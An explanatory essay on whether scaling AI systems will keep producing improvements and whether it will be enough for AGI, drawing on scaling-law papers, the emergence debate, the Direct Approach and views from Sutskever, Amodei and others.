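# Whether AI Scaling Can Keep Improving Without Reaching AGI

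## Two separate claims about scaling

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data or larger models while keeping the method the same. Much of the progress in AI since about 2020 has come from scaling. Whether it will keep working is two separate questions: whether it will keep producing better systems, and whether it will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other.

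Ilya Sutskever gave that pair of answers on 28 November 2025. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded a research company called Safe Superintelligence. In a post on X, he clarified an interview that some had taken as an announcement that scaling was over. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling the current technology would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. A forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), quotes him as writing that it "will continue to be missing". He had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that present methods would "peter out", and in the next sentence that AI "will continue to improve". Those two remarks are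 consistent only if petering out means falling short of the goal. He thinks the missing thing has to do with generalisation, which means doing well on tasks unlike those seen in training.

### What gets scaled

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers can increase compute, data and parameters, and usually increase all three together. The method that uses them is the training recipe, and a claim about scaling means little without a specified recipe.

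In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a model to predict a very large amount of text or other data piece by piece. Loss measures the prediction error. Researchers found that loss falls in a regular way as compute, data and parameters grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. Patel compared the regularity to a law of physics. Sutskever called pre-training "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", because companies could count on some return from buying more compute and data, which they can't do with open-ended research.

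Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The developer sets the model a problem, lets it take thousands of steps, grades the result, and uses the grade to adjust every step that led there. In the simplest version, the model learns only after the attempt is over. RL also needs tasks with a scoring rule, which developers call environments. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how data companies make them. The company hires an expert in a narrow line of work, such as buying foreign companies with borrowed money, and the expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy these environments by the thousand. Scaling RL therefore means paying for more environments and more attempts rather than more web text.

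Developers can also spend compute after training, when the model responds to a user, a stage called inference. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, check it, or try several approaches before it answers. PC Gamer's *Open AI co-founder reckons AI training has hit a wall* pointed to inference as another source of better performance at a time when every company had access to roughly the same training text. Unlike the one-time cost of a training run, the cost of long answers recurs each time someone asks a question.

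The word "scaling" is ambiguous here. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people were posting on Twitter, companies were now using more compute for RL than for pre-training, and that he "wouldn't even call it scaling". Similarly, running a new training method on the same machines could be called scaling or just a better use of the machines. Under a strict definition, scaling means putting more into a given recipe, so changing the recipe doesn't count, however big the computer.

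### Three meanings of "the current paradigm"

Debates about scaling often turn on whether "the current paradigm" will reach AGI. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the word famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn a paradigm is, roughly, a shared achievement that shows a scientific community which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like; most scientists spend their careers extending one, and occasionally a crisis leads them to replace it. People in AI use the word more loosely, for a family of methods that researchers extend without replacing its foundations. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, separates the two kinds of progress in this spirit, with scaling models and data as one pathway and technological paradigm shifts as another. (Genewein's pathways start at AGI and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, but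 the distinction applies just as well to the road before AGI.)

It is hard to decide which methods count as scaling. On the narrowest reading, only pre-training does. That was the subject of dispute in late 2024, when Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued and sceptics concluded that deep learning was hitting a wall. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* answered that pre-training is only one part of AI development. Both sides could be right, because AI systems can keep improving after the gains from scaling up pre-training level off.

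A broader reading includes pre-training followed by RL, long reasoning, and tools such as web search and code execution. This is the most natural reading of Sutskever's clarification, since companies were already scaling this combination in November 2025. But the combination changes over time. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) notes that some people felt something more was needed around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. Someone who said in 2023 that the current paradigm would never reach AGI may have been right about the methods used then, but that tells us little about those used in 2026.

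The widest reading of "the current paradigm" covers deep learning of any kind, meaning any method that trains neural networks with many layers. On this reading, Sutskever's answer is nearly the opposite. When Patel questioned whether a network could learn to judge its own progress halfway through a long task, Sutskever replied that it might be difficult, "but nothing deep learning can't do". He also expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. A headline about "the current paradigm" could therefore report either his great confidence in deep learning or his denial that the present package of methods is enough.

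### What counts as AGI

AGI is as hard to define as scaling. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many fields, at least as well as people. Surveys of AI researchers often use a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that outperform humans at every task.

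Sutskever prefers to test for the ability to learn. "A human being is not an AGI", he told Patel, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on continual learning, which means gaining lasting skills and knowledge after initial training ends. His target is a mind that can learn to do every job, which he compared to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and is eager to start. Such a mind would also need high sample efficiency, meaning it could acquire a skill from little data or practice.

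A system could do 70 per cent of all paid work on the day of its release, using only what it learned in training, yet be unable to learn any trade its developers left out. It would be AGI by the RAND definition but would fail both the every-task test and Sutskever's. His 15-year-old would be useless in almost any job on the first day, and so would not yet be AGI by RAND's definition, but would already meet Sutskever's.

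Real systems can also meet one definition of AGI but not another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarked that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, but "can't be my video editor". GPT-6 can do the hardest intellectual work people do in mathematics, but it can't hold down an ordinary range of jobs.

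Forecasts differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with the same definition, employer and data still reach very different conclusions. From here on, AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, unless a source defines it differently. This definition excludes manual labour and allows AI to fall short of people at a few cognitive tasks.

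### The two claims and their four combinations

The continuation claim is that each further increase in the scale of a stated recipe will produce a better system. The sufficiency claim is that scaling the recipe is enough to reach the chosen bar for AGI.

The term "scaling hypothesis" can mean either claim. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* defines it as the idea that simply increasing data, training time and parameters will improve performance. That definition covers only continued improvement, although the article's subtitle includes a question about a path to AGI.

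Each combination of answers has a proponent or at least an example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is usually cited as answering yes to both questions. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him saying that the rate at which capabilities are increasing "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He is extending a trend without specifying a method, so the remark fits the sufficiency claim only loosely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is an example of answering no to both. Obsolete credits him with the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022 and with arguing in April 2024 that large language models were reaching diminishing returns. Diminishing returns still mean some improvement, so his place in the table depends on how slow progress must be to count as stalled.

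| Will scaling the recipe keep improving systems? | Is the recipe enough for AGI? | Holder or example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dario Amodei |
| Yes | No | Ilya Sutskever |
| No | Yes, in principle | Pre-training that runs out of data, as in *Will scaling work* |
| No | No | Gary Marcus |

People often forget that a recipe could be capable of reaching AGI but run out of inputs first. Patel's 2023 essay *Will scaling work* describes how this might happen with data. To keep up with the compute that the scaling laws require, developers would need about 100,000 times as much data as they seem to have, and making up the difference would take almost 17 doublings in data efficiency. Patel grants that better algorithms, images and video, and repeated passes over the same text would help somewhat, but argues that even generous one-off gains cannot match an exponential demand. Running out of data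 before AGI wouldn't show that the recipe was incapable of reaching it.

Cost can also end scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* makes this argument about RL. If RL takes up 1 per cent of the compute in a training run, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9 per cent. If it takes up half, ten times as much RL makes the whole run 5.5 times as large, and a hundred times as much makes it about 50 times as large. Gains from RL are therefore cheap only while RL is a small share of the budget. It is less certain how close companies were to losing those cheap gains in late 2025, because the post relies on Sutskever's remark about RL spending, and he was relying on Twitter.

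These cases show why sufficiency in principle should be separated from practical sufficiency. A recipe is sufficient in principle if some amount of compute and data would get it to AGI, whether or not anyone could ever supply that amount. It is practically sufficient if it can get there with compute, data and money that people can actually obtain. Practical sufficiency implies continuation at least as far as AGI, because a recipe whose systems fall short of AGI today can reach it only by producing better ones. The entry for a stalled but sufficient recipe therefore has to say "in principle". Practical sufficiency can also change over time, since a training run that nobody can afford in 2026 may be affordable in 2040.

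A recipe that falls short of AGI on its own, at any scale, could still lead there by producing systems that discover the methods it lacks. Patel's change of mind during 2026 illustrates this indirect sufficiency. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he wrote that the models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value" and expected AGI in a decade or two. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Yet eleven days later he still described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence and current systems as worse than humans at almost everything. His opinion of what the models lack had barely changed, but he now expected AI to help supply it, and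 much sooner.

Under the strict usage, AGI that arrived this way would come from a new recipe, so the plain claim that the old recipe is sufficient would be false. That distinction might not matter to an investor who had paid to scale the old recipe. Sutskever's clarification is also compatible with this route, since the missing "something important" could come from his own company's researchers or from the AI systems that lack it.

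## Why steady improvement need not reach the target

Practical sufficiency implies that progress will continue as far as AGI, so showing that progress will stop sooner refutes it. But showing that progress will continue doesn't establish practical sufficiency, because a recipe can improve every year for as long as it is funded and still never reach AGI. For example, if a score starts at 50 and each new model closes half of the remaining gap to 100, the score rises to 75, then to 87.5, and keeps rising with every model without ever reaching a target of 101.

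Whether AI progress looks like this depends on the shape of its curves. The best-studied ones are the scaling laws for pre-training.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted unseen text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

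"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss follows a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The paper reported no sign of the trend bending, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

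Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted this curve to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

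The practical advice from this work was to increase model size and data in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same amount of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the method under a range of disturbances and confirmed the advice.

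The constants have held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got different values, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their floor was 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the 2022 paper.

### Loss that always falls and never arrives

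At Chinchilla's compute budget, Epoch AI's version of the formula predicts a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is an irreducible floor and 0.16 can be reduced by scaling (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Each increase in scale shrinks the reducible part, so the loss falls to 1.90, then 1.86, then 1.84, and keeps falling toward the floor for as long as scale increases.

Suppose that some ability needed for AGI appears only in models with a loss of 1.80 or lower. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. On Epoch AI's constants, the loss stays above 1.80 no matter how much compute and data developers use. Scaling this recipe would then keep lowering the loss without ever producing AGI, so the continuation claim would be true at every scale and the sufficiency claim would be false even in principle.

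With the 2022 constants, the floor is 1.69, and the same target, a loss of 1.80, can be reached with about 120 times Chinchilla's compute. Whether the target can be reached at all therefore depends on which fit of the formula is used, although both fits are based on largely the same training runs.

### A target that is reachable but too expensive

A recipe can also have a target safely above its floor and still fail on cost. To see how cost grows, start with the rule of thumb that training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A compute budget C then fixes the product of N and D at C/6, and the developer has to choose how to split it. At the best split, moving a little compute from model size to data, or back, no longer helps:

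αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This condition keeps the two reducible terms in a constant ratio, so N^α and D^β grow in step. Combined with ND = C/6, it makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into its own term gives the same answer:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Halving the reducible loss therefore multiplies the compute by 2^((α+β)/(αβ)), which is the same as 2^(1/α + 1/β).

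| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Compute exponent, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Compute to cut it to an eighth | about 680,000 times | about 116,000 times |

(The rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed in the body of their paper give 91 instead of 88.)

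Halving the reducible loss once is affordable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a halving takes between two and a little over three years. But suppose AGI requires the reducible loss to halve three times, to an eighth of its present size, and today's training run costs $100 million. At constant prices, a run that achieved this would cost about $12 trillion on Epoch AI's constants and $68 trillion on the 2022 ones. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would lower the cost, though better algorithms change the recipe. Without them, this recipe could reach AGI in principle and would keep improving with more spending, but it would never get there in practice.

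### How firmly anyone knows the floor and the cost

Work from 2026 has made both numbers look less certain. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the 2022 formula predicts poorly when a model is very large or very small for its data, because it treats size and data as if they acted independently. They raised the sum of the two reducible terms to a power k, which they fitted along with the other constants. This cut the average prediction error on the largest held-out runs in their own collection from 5.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

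The estimated floor also dropped, from 1.75 to 1.14 on those runs and from 0.45 to nearly zero on another group's. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the floor has vanished. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data show the total loss but not how much of it is permanent. The compute needed for further progress changes too, since the compute exponent becomes kαβ/(α+β). On Meta's runs, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 70 times the compute under the old formula and roughly 700 times under the new one, although the new formula also counts much more of the loss as reducible.

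The uncertainty would remain even with the right formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept the 2022 formula and looked for every set of constants that matched four published collections of training runs at least as well as the standard fitting method did. They then extended each curve to 300 times the largest run's compute. Equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection, in the compute needed for the same loss. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

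All of these curves go down, but this is less informative than it sounds because the formula can only decrease when its constants are positive. A good fit is evidence that loss has fallen smoothly over the tested range, and successful predictions of larger runs extend that range somewhat. Beyond that range, endless improvement is an assumption of the formula.

### An average that hides a missing ability

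So far the target has been a level of loss, but AGI depends on what systems can do. Suppose it requires ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. Over several generations of models, nine of them rise from 50 to 100 and the tenth stays at zero. The average doubles from 45 to 90, but the last ten points depend entirely on the ability that hasn't improved, so the average may stay at 90 even though its past growth could reasonably lead someone to expect 100 soon. If the tenth ability is continual learning, the final system does no better than the first on Sutskever's test for AGI, and both fail it.

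Loss is also an average, taken over every token in the test text, so it can hide a missing skill in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often. The network's loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. When there are many rare skills, the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each one all at once.

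Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and having it would lower the loss on that token by 5. Learning the skill would then lower the average loss by 0.000005. That drop would be too small to see on a loss curve near 2, so the curve would not show when, or whether, the model learned the skill.

### Sudden skills and the dispute over emergence

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

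In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only when every digit is right, then at 50 per cent accuracy on each digit, with errors independent, it scores 3 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59 per cent. Accuracy per digit rises steadily, while the score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply.

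"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers turned the jumps into smooth curves. Under strict scoring with many more test questions, the small models did slightly better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had listed on a large benchmark appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

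The choice of measure explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two broad exams with smooth measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and still found that performance rose sharply only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting values and found that their results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) also concluded that the choice of measure accounts for some cases, while others show sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside the network during a single training run.

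In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each, on tasks such as continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned the skill, and the models that did learned it abruptly, at an unpredictable point in training. The jump came when the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, settled into the right pattern. Copying that pattern into a version of the model saved just before the jump produced most of the skill early.

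Larger models learned these skills sooner and more reliably, and at the two largest sizes all ten models learned them. This supports the view that scale brings new abilities. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, and the researchers chose skills they knew such models could learn. The result gives no reason to think that every skill becomes reliable at some model size.

The dispute matters less than it might seem to for whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case, a forecaster who gives partial credit when scoring answers can predict an ability only if small models already show some trace of it, because otherwise there is no trend to extend.

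### Predicting task scores

A more direct test is whether researchers can predict scores on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Changing details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices, could turn one pattern into another, and some tasks appeared to show no trend because the models compared had losses that were too similar.

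Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple had more success by predicting accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute, without using loss. Their 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a simple power law to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any model used to fit it. The forecasts missed by about two percentage points on average.

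That is strong evidence for predictable improvement, but two features of the method limit what it can show about whether scaling is enough to reach the target. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those results were noisy. Their law therefore describes how an ability grows once it has begun to appear. Their main formula also assumes that accuracy would reach 100 per cent with unlimited compute. They offer a variant with a lower maximum for benchmarks that contain faulty questions, but a lower maximum would also be needed for any benchmark on which the training recipe itself could not reach 100 per cent.

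Both studies could be right. Prediction works well when the training recipe and the ratio of data to parameters stay fixed and the skill has already started to develop. It gets much worse when the data or the training method changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats the training data as determining a curve of abilities, the loss as a position along that curve, and the scaling law as the resources needed to reach that position. If the curve for a given body of data never passes through some ability, a lower loss won't produce it.

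### Three premises that would close the gap

An argument that steady improvement will lead to AGI must therefore show how lower loss translates into ability, what threshold has to be reached, and that reaching it is affordable. Scaling might be enough for AGI even if nobody can show these things, but a falling loss curve alone can't establish that it is.

The link between average loss and task performance has to cover every ability that AGI requires, including those that barely affect average loss. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that the original scaling laws concern how accurately a model predicts text like its training text, whereas the goal of AI research was to produce intelligent behaviour. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to improve the link by using the losses on individual tokens. It argues that a single average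 passed through a standard S-shaped curve is too crude to predict performance on every task.

The link between loss and ability is even weaker under current training methods, because reinforcement learning can change what a model does without making it better at predicting web text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different measures predicted the ranking of 18 reasoning models from different families on hard exams. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Measures based on how well each model anticipated the steps of expert solutions reached 0.81. So better predictors of ability exist, but they have to be built from examples of the relevant kind of work, and the loss formula doesn't forecast their values.

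Nobody has measured the threshold for AGI. Some forecasters use an estimate of the brain's computing power and predict when training runs will match it. Sarma and colleagues object that these estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters have assumed without demonstrating that matching the brain's compute yields AGI. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", discussed in the next section, tries to derive a threshold from loss.

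Given a threshold, the scaling law supplies a price. If today's run has compute C₀ and loss L₀, and AGI needs a loss of T, then the required compute is

C₀ × ((L₀ − E)/(T − E))^(1/α + 1/β)

provided that T is above the floor and that developers can find the data, since each halving of the reducible loss on Epoch AI's constants takes 6.7 times as much text. The price is extremely sensitive to the threshold when T is close to E. On the same constants, moving T from 1.85 to 1.83, a change of about 1 per cent, makes the run about 200 times as expensive.

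## The view that scaling will continue and will be enough

The writer Gwern Branwen set out the classic argument for this view in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of GPT-2. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers must also find the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece, but can then scale each piece.

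The argument for the strong version rests on what a model must learn to predict text. Gwern measures the loss in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8. A model that knows how common each letter is gets down to about 5, one that knows some spelling to 3 or 4, and one that has begun to link words into sentences to about 2. People score about 0.7. When a model gets close to that, its remaining mistakes concern things like whether a character in a story is still alive, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Fixing each of these mistakes lowers the average loss very little. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits.

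Gwern accepts that important skills barely move the average loss, but argues that this favours scaling. If only the hard skills are left to learn, a model whose loss keeps falling must be learning them. That seems right for a model that reaches human-level prediction. But it doesn't show that anyone can afford to train one, and under a power law the last reductions in loss are the most expensive. Gwern also raises this doubt, suggesting that the method might need more text than exists, or that models might keep absorbing surface facts indefinitely.

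GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. Gwern had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on trend. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. Two years later Gwern reported that "the curves have not bent". The method behind these results is essentially pre-training.

### Counting orders of magnitude

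Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and attributes the jump to three causes. Compute for leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner calls the third cause "unhobbling", which covers changes, such as step-by-step reasoning and tools, that let a model use abilities it already has.

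He expected compute and algorithms together to deliver another 100,000-fold gain in the four years after GPT-4, enough for a second jump of the same size. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". But the yearly growth rates for compute and algorithms combine to only a 10,000-fold gain over four years. Reaching 100,000-fold would require the largest computing cluster he considered plausible, which would cost over $100 billion.

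Aschenbrenner's argument relies on better methods as well as bigger models, though he is often read as saying that bigger models alone will be enough. Two of the three sources of progress he counts are improvements in method. He warned that pre-training was running out of web text and that without something new "we'd plateau".

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei says he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of factors: raw compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items related to numerical stability. He counts both predicting text and reaching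 a goal in RL as objectives that can keep scaling, so his recipe is pre-training followed by RL on a widening range of tasks.

He supports the RL half by analogy with pre-training, where GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly, and generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which learned from a broad range of web text. RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects generalisation to appear there too. He also reports that scores on a wide variety of RL tasks rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, but he gives no figures, and Patel points out that RL has no publicly known scaling law.

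Patel pressed Amodei on continual learning, since a human video editor gets better over six months on the job and a model doesn't. Amodei answered that a model can learn within its context, the text it can take in at once, and that a million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person. Coding agents already do well by reading the whole codebase into their context. Patel replied that coding is unusual because the codebase serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei concluded that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he said he didn't know for sure.

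That target is higher than AGI as defined here. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks at a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He told Patel he was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive within ten years, and had a hunch, closer to 50/50, that it would take one to three. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 per cent to possible shocks, such as a war over Taiwan, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He thinks skill is already spreading from checkable tasks to these, but accepts that it might not spread completely.

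His essays are less careful than the interview in moving from the claim that scaling will continue to the claim that it will be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) cites the 2020 work of Kaplan and colleagues for scaling laws that predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", and concludes that another year or two of this increase will probably be enough. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. In the earlier essay, Amodei makes the more defensible claim that models get predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill "we are able to measure", and grants that the continuation of the trend "is not certain". Lockwood, commenting on that essay, objects that people are reinterpreting scaling laws to keep them true, as they once did with Moore's law about computer chips.

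The leaders of other laboratories differ in their views. According to Sarma and colleagues, some of them put AGI one to four years away. *AGI, ASI, A*I* collects undated remarks in which Sam Altman of OpenAI says that everything seen so far suggests it will happen, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects to need "one or two big innovations" as well as scale. By September 2026 some of the most confident leaders were asking for restraint. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist said no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed, and Amodei told CBS News that the pace was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". These calls for restraint suggest that they believe their own forecasts, but are not evidence that the forecasts are right.

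### The Direct Approach

None of these statements gives a threshold level of loss at which a model would be good enough. The best attempt to supply one is the "Direct Approach" of Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They reason that if an expert judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be about as good at writing them as the scientist. So they work out how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart.

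Suppose the judge starts at even odds between human and machine. Let ε be the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss on human text, measured in nats, the units of a loss based on natural logarithms. When an ideal judge reads human text, the logarithm of the odds in favour of "human" rises by ε per token on average. To be 99 per cent sure, the judge needs odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Therefore

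tokens needed ≈ 4.6/ε

Liu notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs. Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply that time by a slowdown factor. They averaged the guesses of Epoch AI's staff to estimate that the factor is between about 10 and 290.

Chinchilla, the 2022 model from the previous section, had a reducible loss of about 0.16, calculated with Epoch AI's constants. Halving that four times gives about 0.01.

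| | ε = 0.16 (Chinchilla) | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 29 | 460 |
| Tokens a human judge needs, with a slowdown of 50 | about 1,400 | 23,000 |
| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | 1 | about 5 million |
| Training text, in tokens | 1.4 trillion | about 2,600 trillion |

A text of 23,000 tokens is longer than most scientific papers. It is also within the range of lengths, roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens, that Epoch AI's staff guessed would be enough for AI to transform the economy.

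### Whether the compute and data can be had

At the historical growth rate of four- to sixfold a year, compute would reach five million times Chinchilla's in about nine to eleven years, counting from 2022. That is between 75,000 and 370,000 times GPT-4's compute, on the estimates Aschenbrenner quotes. His forecast of a 100,000-fold gain by the end of 2027 falls within that range. This is probably the strongest quantitative case that scaling will be enough, because it gives a definite target and a date not far off.

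However, the agreement depends on some generous choices. Better algorithms account for about a hundredfold of Aschenbrenner's gain, so the agreement supports a claim about training methods that keep improving. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, reaching the same ε would take nearly 600 million times Chinchilla's compute instead of 5 million times.

Data is a harder problem than compute. Aschenbrenner puts the largest public crawl of the web at about 30 trillion tokens after deduplication, and says that repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. Even if every pass were as good as new text, that would be 480 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what the table requires. The 100,000-fold data shortfall in *Will scaling work* comes from a similar calculation with a stricter threshold of 10³⁵ operations. That essay quotes Amodei's 2023 answer that developers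 can generate data in many ways, and his guess that "this will not be a blocker". RL has since supplied a great deal of new training material, but this scaling law is about human text, and RL doesn't supply more of that.

### Whether the scaling law holds that far

The calculation also assumes that the formula holds over a range millions of times wider than the one Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and that the formula's loss floor, E, is the true unpredictability of human text. No finite amount of compute reaches that floor, but Barnett argues in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that human-level performance requires only a loss slightly above it.

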